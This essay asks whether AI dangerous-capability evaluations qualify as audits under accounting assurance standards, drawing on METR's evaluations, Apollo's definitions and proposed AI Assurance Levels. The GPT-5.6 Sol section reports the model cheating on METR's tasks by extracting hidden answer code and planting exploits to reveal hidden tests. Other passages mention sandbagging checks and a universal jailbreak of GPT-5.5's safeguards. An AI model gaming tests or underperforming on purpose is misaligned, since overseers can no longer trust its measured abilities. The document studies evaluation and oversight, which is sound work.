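# Whether dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models count as audits in the assurance profession's sense

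## What the assurance profession means by an audit

To accountants, an audit is an independent professional's examination of something a company has reported, ending in a signed opinion that outsiders can rely on. AI developers, testing organisations, legislators and campaigners now also use "audit" for several kinds of AI testing. Whether the word fits depends on how far those tests meet the assurance profession's requirements for signing an opinion.

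A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A bias audit statistically compares an automated system's outcomes across demographic groups, as New York City's Local Law 144 requires for hiring tools. Red-teaming is adversarial probing for failures without a fixed list of requirements to check.

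The profession already has rules for work on subjects other than a company's accounts, set out in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB writes international standards for accountants, and national bodies adopt them as their own, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did with its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). The standard governs assurance engagements, in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence on a subject, measures it against criteria and reports a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence. The IAASB's companion text, the International Framework for Assurance Engagements, lists five elements of such an engagement: a relationship between three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report.

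None of the five involves money. Suppose a cement company publishes a statement of how much carbon dioxide its plants emitted last year. Its lenders want to know whether to believe the number, so the company hires someone to check it. The profession does this work routinely, and every part of the standard applies to it.

### The parties, and who may sign

An assurance engagement needs at least three parties. The responsible party, here the cement company, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner is the independent professional who does the work and signs the conclusion. The intended users, here the lenders and perhaps a regulator, are the people the practitioner writes the report for, and they may rely on it. Someone must also measure the emissions, and someone must engage the practitioner and agree the terms. The rules allow the cement company to do both, and it often will.

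The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The responsible party can be one of the intended users but not the only one. If the cement company wants a check only for its own use, it and the practitioner may agree to apply the principles of the standard, but the report must then state that only the company may use it.

Companies routinely pay to have their own statements checked, so an AI developer's paying its own tester does not by itself disqualify the work. The IAASB requires independence, both of mind and in appearance. Everyone on the team must follow the accountants' international code of ethics or rules at least as demanding. The code has detailed rules on loans, shareholdings, family ties, gifts, contingent fees and recent jobs with the client. The firm must also have a system of quality control that meets a similar requirement.

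The practitioner need not be an accountant. Competent people from other fields may claim compliance with ISAE 3000 if they work under ethical and quality-control rules as strict as the accountants' own, and the report must name those rules. AI evaluators could therefore qualify, though the condition is fairly hard for a young field to meet. An accounting firm could also hire machine-learning specialists as experts. The partner in charge would still need enough competence in the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion, because using an expert does not reduce that responsibility.

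### Subject matter and criteria

The subject matter is whatever is measured using the criteria. It must be identifiable and consistently measurable, so that a practitioner can gather evidence about the result. These requirements are not hard to meet. The IAASB's list of possible subjects includes greenhouse gases, procedures for hiring staff, the design of a company's controls, the size of a leased property and "the fitness for purpose of a software package". An AI model is therefore not ruled out merely because it is software.

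Most of the difficulty lies in the criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging the subject. Without them, readers could each interpret any conclusion in their own way. For the cement company, the criteria are a protocol that specifies which plants and gases to count, how to convert tonnes of fuel into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and how to present the total. The choice of criteria affects the result even when everyone is honest. One company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases within three months. The two measures will give different answers about the same customers.

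The IAASB requires suitable criteria to have five characteristics. Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions; a lender worried about carbon taxes gets little from a protocol that covers only office electricity. Complete criteria include everything that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions, so the protocol cannot ignore the kilns. Reliable criteria allow different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria produce information free from bias, so the protocol cannot let the company pick the conversion factor that makes its emissions look lowest. Understandable criteria produce information that the intended users can follow. Vague descriptions of expectations and judgements of one individual's experiences are not suitable criteria. The users must also have access to the criteria so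 that they can tell what the conclusion means.

Where the criteria come from affects how much work the practitioner has to do on them. Established criteria are those that a law or regulation lays down, or that a recognised body of experts issues after a transparent process. The practitioner may presume that they are suitable unless something suggests otherwise, though an expert body's criteria must also be relevant to what the users need to know. Specially developed criteria are designed for the particular engagement. They are permissible, but the practitioner cannot presume that they are suitable and has to examine whether they are. They are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its users. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users or the engaging party to acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes. The practitioner must warn readers in the report that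 criteria designed for a specific purpose may produce information that is unsuitable for any other.

If the cement company's engineers wrote their own protocol, the engagement could still go ahead, but the company would have chosen the criteria by which others judge it. The practitioner has to consider who selected the criteria, and how much room they leave for bias, before deciding whether the engagement has a rational purpose. If the protocol is sound for kiln emissions but unsuitable for the supply chain, the practitioner can report on the kilns alone, and the report may need to say that it does not cover the rest.

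### Evidence and scepticism

A practitioner needs sufficient appropriate evidence, which means enough evidence that is both relevant and reliable. Collecting more evidence may not make up for poor quality. The IAASB offers some rules of thumb for judging reliability, and cautions that they have exceptions. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when the practitioner observes something directly rather than inferring it or hearing about it, and when it is written rather than spoken. In the cement case, a fuel supplier's delivery records count for more than a plant manager's recollection, and watching an engineer read a gas meter counts for more than asking whether anyone read it.

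The practitioner must also ask the company for a written representation, a formal statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. Both the representation and a refusal to sign it count as evidence. But a representation cannot replace other evidence that the practitioner could reasonably expect to obtain, and it is never sufficient evidence on its own of anything it covers.

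The practitioner must exercise professional scepticism throughout the engagement. She plans the work on the assumption that the statement may be materially wrong, watches for conflicting evidence, and questions the reliability of documents and answers. She may treat records as genuine until she has reason to doubt them, but believing that the company's staff are honest does not relieve her of the duty to be sceptical.

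Practitioners use professional judgement to decide how much evidence is enough, and that judgement depends partly on materiality. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the intended users. In one of the IAASB's illustrations, the criteria permit an error rate of 10% and a test finds 9%. The result is a pass, but it is so close to the limit that the risk of a wrong conclusion may be too high without more work. AI developers often commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability, so a test result just below that level raises a similar problem.

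Sometimes the practitioner can't get evidence directly, for example because the cement company bars her from one of its plants. If she can get what she needs another way, the restriction doesn't affect her conclusion. If she can't, she has to qualify her conclusion, decline to give one, or resign where the law allows it. If the company proposes a restriction before she accepts the job, and she believes it will leave her unable to reach a conclusion, she must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires her to.

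### The conclusion

The work ends with a signed and dated written report. The report names the criteria, the level of assurance and the standard the practitioner followed. It also states who was responsible for what, summarises the work, and clearly separates the conclusion from any findings or recommendations. A badge or seal on a website is acceptable only if readers can also access a written report that supports it.

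A practitioner's conclusion gives one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the practitioner expresses it as a positive opinion. The IAASB gives this example: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." For the cement company, the practitioner would write that in her opinion the emissions statement follows the protocol in all material respects. The assurance is not absolute because she tests only a selection of items and because the evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive.

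Limited assurance is a lower level of confidence, and the practitioner expresses it in the negative. The specimen wording refers to the procedures performed and the evidence obtained, then states that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that" the entity has materially failed to comply. The practitioner does less work than for reasonable assurance. She may examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff, and do little or no testing of the company's internal controls. The report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given, and it must describe the work in enough detail for readers to judge how much assurance the conclusion provides.

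Limited assurance shares some requirements with reasonable assurance, so it is not a fallback for engagements that cannot meet the full standard. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and the threshold for a material error is the same. A practitioner who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. The assurance must also be meaningful, which means that it is likely to raise users' confidence by more than a trivial amount. The IAASB adds that in some cases a wrong conclusion could have such grave consequences for users that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them. This point applies fairly easily to tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

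A practitioner does not always give a clean conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, she approves the statement "except for" some matter. In an adverse conclusion, she finds that the statement is pervasively wrong. In a disclaimer, she explains that she could not get enough evidence and gives no conclusion. Each of these applies to a particular date or period, and a conclusion about a process does not guarantee that the process will keep working.

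### Who does the measuring, and when there is no opinion

The cement company measured its own emissions and the practitioner checked the result. This is an attestation engagement in the international sense, in which another party measures the subject and the practitioner gives a conclusion on the measurement. In a direct engagement the practitioner does both, so she would take the readings at the plants, calculate the total and give a conclusion on it.

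The IAASB concedes that a practitioner in a direct engagement is not independent of a figure she has produced, though she remains independent of the company and its emissions. She must also support her figure with evidence as good as she would need to check somebody else's. Where the calibration of the gas monitors matters, she would calibrate them herself or test another person's calibration, whereas a bookkeeper who only compiled the emissions statement would not check it. The company cannot turn the engagement into an attestation afterwards by signing a statement that it accepts responsibility for the figure.

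An outside group that runs its own capability tests on a model is doing the measuring, so its work could qualify only as a direct engagement, if at all. A practitioner who checks the test results a developer has published would be doing attestation. ISAE 3000 is written mainly for attestation, but practitioners may also apply it to direct engagements, adapting it as needed.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner settle on a list of steps, the practitioner carries them out, and the report gives the factual findings without an opinion. A lender might ask an accountant to compare fifty fuel invoices with a cement company's totals. The report would state how many matched, and the lender would draw its own conclusions. In an assurance engagement, by contrast, the practitioner decides which procedures to perform and how far to take them, and has to do more if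 something unexpected turns up. If a developer gives an outside tester a fixed set of tests, the tester can run them honestly without anyone giving an opinion.

Consulting also falls outside assurance, since consultants generally work only for the client's use and benefit. But the IAASB treats any service that meets the definition of an assurance engagement as one, even if the parties call it consulting.

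### The American vocabulary

Accountants in the United States do much the same work under different names. The PCAOB, the regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies, allows an accountant to issue an examination report, a review report or an agreed-upon procedures report (*AT Section 101, Attest Engagements*). The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body, uses the same three names in its attestation standards. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by Shea Brown of the AI audit firm BABL AI (2026), describes those standards as substantively equivalent to ISAE 3000, but only in passing and without argument.

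"Attestation" has different meanings in international and American usage. Internationally, it describes an engagement in which someone other than the practitioner measures the subject. In the United States, it covers the whole family of engagements, including agreed-upon procedures, which the international standard does not count as assurance. American practitioners were also late to adopt direct engagements under that heading, in which they give an opinion on a subject that no other party has measured first. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA's New Direct Examination Engagements Standard Uses a Practitioner's Expertise* (2020) describes the change that allowed this.

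| What the practitioner does | International term | US term |
|---|---|---|
| Checks another party's measurement and gives a positive opinion | Attestation engagement, reasonable assurance | Assertion-based examination |
| Measures the subject and gives a positive opinion | Direct engagement, reasonable assurance | Direct examination |
| Does less work and reports whether anything suggests a material error | Limited assurance engagement | Review |
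| Carries out agreed steps and reports findings, with no opinion | Agreed-upon procedures (not assurance) | Agreed-upon procedures (a form of attestation) |

The AICPA is now rewriting these standards. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*, reports that a draft published in February would replace the sections on common concepts, examinations and reviews, and add two sections on sustainability information. The AICPA proposed the changes because clients increasingly ask for work beyond financial statements, in areas such as sustainability, digital assets and cybersecurity. Bramwell does not list AI among these areas. The comment period closed on 30 June 2026, and adoption would follow in 2027. The new rules would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, with earlier use allowed.

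The US Government Accountability Office, which sets auditing standards for government bodies, broadly supported the plan in its comment letter (GAO 2026). It objected to a proposed sustainability review that would require much more than inquiries and analytical procedures, because users might think it gave more assurance than other reviews. In its view, accountants should perform an examination if a review is not enough. GAO also agreed that the draft properly aligns the requirements for reasonable assurance in an examination with those in an audit of financial statements. American accountants can therefore examine a subject unrelated to accounts as rigorously as they would audit financial statements, but the work is still called an examination rather than an audit.

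### Where the word "audit" belongs

In strict professional usage, "audit" applies only to financial statements. The full title of ISAE 3000 is "Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information", and the IAASB keeps audits in a separate series, the International Standards on Auditing. The IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2021) follows the same division. A practitioner who examines the cement company's emissions to the highest level of assurance the profession offers will issue an independent assurance report, which the profession does not consider inferior for not being called an audit.

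The texts are a little less strict than this suggests. ISAE 3000's list of definitions does not include "audit". The closest thing to a ban is in the Framework, where the IAASB explains that a practitioner's report on non-assurance work avoids "inappropriately using the words 'assurance,' 'audit' or 'review'". The Framework is not a standard and imposes no requirements, and the passage concerns practitioners, not AI companies or city councils. The board also refers to internal audit functions and public sector audit organisations, whose work goes well beyond checking accounts. Legislators use the word even more loosely. European Union law requires "audits" of very large online platforms, and as Brown notes, the European Commission specified reasonable assurance for them.

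Strictly, then, no AI audit is an audit, because an AI model is not a set of accounts. That is correct but not very useful, because the same reasoning excludes the emissions engagement, which the profession readily accepts as its own work. The Framework passage addresses the risk that readers will see the word "audit" on work that gives no assurance and rely on it as though it did. This suggests that a fairer test is whether a capability evaluation or a bias audit is an assurance engagement of any kind, attestation or direct, at either level.

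Subject matter seldom determines whether an evaluation counts as an audit, since almost anything identifiable and measurable qualifies. That leaves six things to check: the other four of the Framework's five elements, the professional standards on which ISAE 3000 depends, and legal liability, which the IAASB leaves to the law of each jurisdiction.

1. Parties: does an independent practitioner report on the developer's system to somebody other than the developer?
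2. Criteria: are there suitable benchmarks, can the users see them, and who chose them?
3. Evidence: did the practitioner decide what to test, and obtain enough good evidence without leaning on the developer's word?
4. Conclusion: does a signed report give a conclusion against the criteria, at a stated level of assurance, or does it only list findings?
5. Professional standards: which rules on ethics, independence and quality control bind the practitioner?
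6. Liability: if the conclusion is wrong and somebody has relied on it, who answers for it in law?

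## The view that capability evaluations are tests, not audits

Some organisations that test frontier models say they are not auditing them. The clearest case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer. In March 2023, while it was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), it reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took it for an auditor. On 30 May 2024, Beth Barnes, by then METR's head of research, wrote in a post titled *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that METR had not audited either model and had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

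Barnes gave four reasons. METR's staff worked under non-disclosure agreements. They had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to deploy. And the staff lacked the access they needed for a proper evaluation. To show this, Barnes quoted OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-4. ARC's testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better. OpenAI conceded that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities.

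An accountant would consider these serious defects. If the tester is barred from reporting to outsiders, the developer is the only intended user, which the IAASB does not allow. If the tester cannot get the final version of the model, that is the kind of restriction that requires a practitioner to qualify her conclusion or give none.

But these are defects in the terms of the work. A tester with full access, a right to publish and a formal role in the release decision would have none of them. Barnes described the early tests as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", so she seems to have thought that a better version could be an audit. Her post is strong evidence about what METR did in 2023 but rather weak evidence about capability testing in general. She comes closer to a general view when she adds that METR's priority is the science of evaluations, and that it need not be an auditor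 to succeed at that. On this account, METR designs the tests, and a government, another outside group or the developer's own staff can use them.

METR still avoids the word "audit" and describes its output as "measurement research and applied assessments", which it publishes so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a large amount of free model access from them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with the developer. METR says it did them partly to understand the models and partly "to pilot third-party evaluator arrangements". It has also begun reviewing developers' own risk reports, and in May METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's did not adequately support its conclusion.

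The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also avoids "audit". It uses "third-party assessments" for outside work that confirms a developer's evaluations or safety claims.

### Generating facts and analysing evidence

A better contract would remove Barnes's objections, but Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers a more lasting reason to keep testing and auditing apart. He distinguishes fact generation from evidence analysis in a post on third-party risk assessment. Giving a model a set of hacking tasks and reporting how many it solved is fact generation. Evidence analysis means using that result and what the developer says about its safeguards and security to work out how dangerous the model is.

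Shlegeris thinks the two jobs probably need different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. He suspects that, in the period of greatest risk, outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts and developers should report the rest. The analyst would then work several steps away from anyone running a test. In security, for example, he doubts that it helps much for the people who try to break into a company's systems to work in the same organisation as the people who assess the company's overall risk.

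He finds it "pretty weird" that writers conflate the two so often, and he names two widely cited papers, *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, as examples. He classifies the dangerous-capability evaluations of METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, as fact generation. He also regards these evaluators as producing an assessment rather than reviewing someone else's.

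The complaint is partly right, because a reader who hears that a model has passed an audit will probably suppose that somebody weighed the whole case for releasing it, and a team that has only run hacking tasks has not done that. But auditors routinely generate facts too. The practitioner at the cement company may calibrate a gas monitor or watch an engineer read a meter, and this doesn't make her less of an auditor. Shlegeris's distinction shows that generating facts is not enough for an audit, but it does not rule out the same person doing both.

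Brown draws the line in much the same place, in terms closer to the accountants' own. Engineers call their work on a system "testing, evaluation, verification and validation". For Brown, assurance is a separate layer above this, in which an independent practitioner applies professional judgement to the resulting evidence and issues an opinion that somebody else can reasonably rely on. He adds in brackets that this is not always true, because direct and attestation engagements differ, and the whole view depends on that qualification.

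### The vocabulary of testing

Part of the disagreement is about words. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen complains that people use "red teaming", "auditing" and "evaluation" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposed definitions to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and asked it to standardise the terms.

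Apollo defines an evaluation as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". These properties include capabilities (what a system can do), propensities (how likely it is to do it in different settings) and alignment (how far its tendencies match what people intend). Benchmarking and red-teaming are types of evaluation. A benchmark estimates how likely a system is to behave in a particular way over a range of inputs. A red team searches for a capability to show that it exists, and makes no claim about how often it would appear in typical use. Apollo uses "auditing" for a wider set of practices that includes evaluations, governance auditing and compliance auditing.

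Apollo's definitions favour the view that evaluations are tests, because they make an evaluation part of an audit, roughly as a blood test is part of a medical examination. A doctor who has done only the blood test has not done the examination. The definitions don't help much with deciding when an audit is complete, though, because Apollo defines auditing by listing activities, two of which already have "auditing" in their names, and mentions neither criteria nor a conclusion.

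Apollo acknowledges in a footnote that general standards such as ISO/IEC 17000:2020 already define auditing, but it expects the word to mean something different for powerful general-purpose models. ISO/IEC 17000 sets out the vocabulary of conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. This tradition is separate from the accountants', and it usefully has a different word for each activity.

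| Term | Meaning in conformity assessment | Applied to a bicycle helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of an object by following a procedure | A laboratory drops the helmet and records the force that reaches a dummy head |
| Inspection | Examining an object and determining whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones | An inspector examines the shell and straps and judges whether the helmet is sound |
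| Audit | Obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets specified requirements | An auditor compares the factory's production controls with a quality standard |
| Attestation | Issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the object has met the requirements | The manufacturer or an outside body states that the helmet meets the safety standard |
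| Certification | Attestation by a third party | An independent body issues a certificate for the helmet |

A capability test counts as testing in the ISO sense because the tester follows a procedure to determine a characteristic of the model, such as the share of hacking tasks it can solve. She doesn't need a pass mark to do this. If she goes on to judge whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, her work moves towards inspection, because she is using professional judgement to compare the model with a general requirement. Her work is an ISO audit only if she also gathers the other relevant information and evaluates all of it against specified requirements. ISO also uses "attestation" in a third sense, different from the two that accountants use.

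Certification can differ even more from capability testing. Brown points out that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, shows that a company manages its AI risks in the required way, not how any particular model behaves.

### An evaluation step by step

Definitions alone don't settle the question, because evaluators do more in practice than the word "test" suggests. On 26 June METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

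METR used its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a set of software tasks, to measure the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. It does not measure how long the agent runs. Evaluators fit a curve of the model's success rate against the time a person would need, then find the point where success falls to 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, 31 of the tasks would each take a person eight hours or more. These long tasks matter most for a strong model, since it will solve most of the short ones.

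OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to key claims from a METR questionnaire about risk. This was much better access than ARC had to GPT-4, but METR does not list fine-tuning access among the things OpenAI provided.

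Elicitation means trying to draw out the most a model can do. METR ran the model in a ReAct harness, software that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. OpenAI also gave outside assessors a guide to setting up its own harness, Codex.

The scoring went badly because METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to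 more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of the informative long tasks.

METR concluded that none of these figures was a robust measurement. It instead relied on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

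OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR says there was an informal understanding that they were checking for confidential information, and that it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or the tone as a result. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Lucas Sato of METR had earlier used similar words about another published evaluation that OpenAI reviewed.

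### The evaluation against the checklist

None of the six parts of an assurance engagement is fully present in this evaluation. Four are partly present and two are missing.

The parties needed for an assurance engagement are partly present. OpenAI is the responsible party, METR is a separate organisation that accepts no payment for the work, and METR publishes for the public. The obstacle is OpenAI's right to block some of the conclusions. A practitioner whose client can veto an unfavourable opinion is not reporting freely to the intended users, even if the client never uses the veto. Confidentiality is compatible with assurance, since accountants also keep their clients' secrets, and METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. METR also depends on developers' goodwill for access, and it acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to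 March 2026)* that the need for good relationships affected some judgement calls in that separate exercise.

METR had criteria of a kind. It had a standard rule for scoring cheating before it saw the results, and it could judge the model against OpenAI's Critical threshold. But OpenAI, the responsible party, wrote that threshold, and METR does not say what time horizon would reach it. Reliable criteria should also lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results, but a different, defensible way of treating the same attempts multiplies the estimate by six, and counting every cheat as a success multiplies it by more than twenty.

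The evaluation also partly meets the profession's requirement for evidence. METR chose and ran its own tasks, as the profession would want, but after its main measurement failed, it relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores. A practitioner may use information from the company she is examining, but she has to test its reliability or find support for it elsewhere, and METR reports doing neither. OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire resemble a written representation, which is never sufficient evidence alone. The evaluation also stops fitting Shlegeris's classification at this point, because METR set out to generate a fact but ended up analysing evidence that OpenAI had generated.

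METR gives its conclusion in a public, dated summary that names the threshold, and it acknowledges that its figures are weak. But it states no level of assurance. "We do not believe" could express anything from high confidence to an informed guess, and the reader has no standard wording to tell which. If asked to report only on a time horizon, an assurance practitioner in METR's position would probably have issued a disclaimer, because she could not measure it reliably. METR's tests alone could not support its opinion about the Critical threshold.

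Capability evaluations lack the professional standards that govern audits. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses the conflicts it cannot remove, but it does not claim to follow the assurance standard ISAE 3000, or ethical and quality-control rules as strict as those for accountants.

Evaluators also do not accept liability. METR candidly warns the public not to rely on it for accountability through this evaluation. A practitioner does nearly the opposite when she signs an opinion for others to rely on.

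### The nearest professional equivalent

The category of agreed-upon procedures fits a contractor who runs a developer's fixed set of biology questions and reports only the score. METR went beyond this by choosing the tests and deciding how to score them. When the tests proved unreliable, it looked for other evidence and still gave an opinion.

That is the basic structure of a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring herself. Direct engagements are the main difficulty for the view that evaluations are tests *and therefore* not audits. Measuring the model does not disqualify METR, but this evaluation fails to qualify because it lacks other elements of an audit, including the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion and rules that would bind METR as a professional. Its nearest equivalent is an incomplete direct engagement.

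Someone who holds the view could reply that completing it would be pointless for now, because with results as unstable as GPT-5.6 Sol's, the practitioner would end up disclaiming a conclusion. This is probably right for that model. But the objection is about the quality of one measurement, and it would no longer apply if METR built tasks that were harder to cheat on.

A better way to defend the view is to have one party do the measuring and another give the opinion. Brown notes that under ISAE 3000 a specialised technical firm can measure the subject while the developer remains the responsible party. METR could test the model, and an independent practitioner could then examine METR's result and sign a conclusion on it as an attestation engagement. The evaluation would be a test in the full sense, and any audit would be the practitioner's work. Shlegeris's doubts about combining the two jobs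 in one organisation also support separating them. METR would still need good access and sound tasks, since the practitioner could hardly give a clean conclusion on a figure that METR itself does not trust.

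## The view that evaluations are a first level of audit

Brown separates the test from the opinion, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and co-authors, January 2026) puts both on one scale and calls the whole scale auditing. Not every co-author endorses every claim in the paper. Brundage, who used to do policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits, in the same month (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

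Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves verification, evaluation or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For a frontier AI audit, the auditor must also be a third party with deep access to non-public information.

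In accounting terms, verifying a developer's claims is close to attestation, and judging its practices against standards is close to a direct engagement. The definitions are also consistent with Barnes and Brown's view that a test alone is not an audit. The disagreement is over how little a tester has to add before the work becomes an audit.

### Why testing one model can mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an auditor can be right about the model she tested and still give people the wrong idea about its developer. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may test the flagship product while the developer runs a riskier model internally. The developer may change a filter or add a tool after she has finished, so her results describe a configuration no longer in use. A model that refuses harmful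 requests in a chat window may still do harm when connected to other software and left to work for hours. And a developer with a well-defended public product may fail to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran into the problem of changing configurations when it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for bypassing the safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the fault, but the institute could not properly check the final configuration. Its finding was accurate for the version it had tested, but OpenAI released a different version to the public.

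A full audit would therefore cover a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. This is a good argument against drawing conclusions about a company from one test. But a narrow engagement could still be an audit, because the cement practitioner may report on the kilns alone as long as she makes that limit clear.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own rough estimates, and the last column shows when they thought, as of January 2026, each level would be feasible.

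| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary software interface, with safety filters on or off; its raw reasoning; some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
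| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; hardware; facilities at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a small team runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, does some red-teaming, reads the documents it receives and interviews key staff about how the company is organised. After three weeks it might report, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The team can catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents, and basic safeguard failures. It will miss capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation,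 differences between the documents and what staff do, undisclosed systems, and anything the company deliberately conceals.

AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described. They red-team more thoroughly, and they look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They check that the model they examined is the one released, and they ask staff how release decisions work in practice. They might conclude that they reproduced the developer's capability evaluations and that the developer followed its release procedure. This level can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice. But the auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the developer is not actively deceiving them, so they can miss secret training runs, problems outside the sample and sophisticated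 fraud.

At AAL-3, several accredited organisations stay for years, monitoring models and computing use automatically and reviewing major decisions as the developer makes them. They could conclude that they had seen every major training run and that the computing records ruled out an undisclosed one above an agreed size. They would catch most concealment, though compromised monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties could still prevent them from detecting it. Somebody other than the developer must pay them, which is stricter than the assurance profession's rule.

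AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would take the other's word. The auditors would destructively test hardware samples for tampering, inspect sites without warning and offer bounties to whistleblowers. They could determine whether a developer had kept to agreed restrictions on training, even if it tried to deceive them, and would detect fairly small hidden training runs. The remaining risks would be evasion techniques unknown to the system's designers and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

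Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. They think all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

Nobody appears to have publicly labelled an engagement AAL-2 since then. Brundage mentions in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI plans pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. The nearest candidate is METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls it a "deep-access investigation" that took some of her colleagues a few months. They estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

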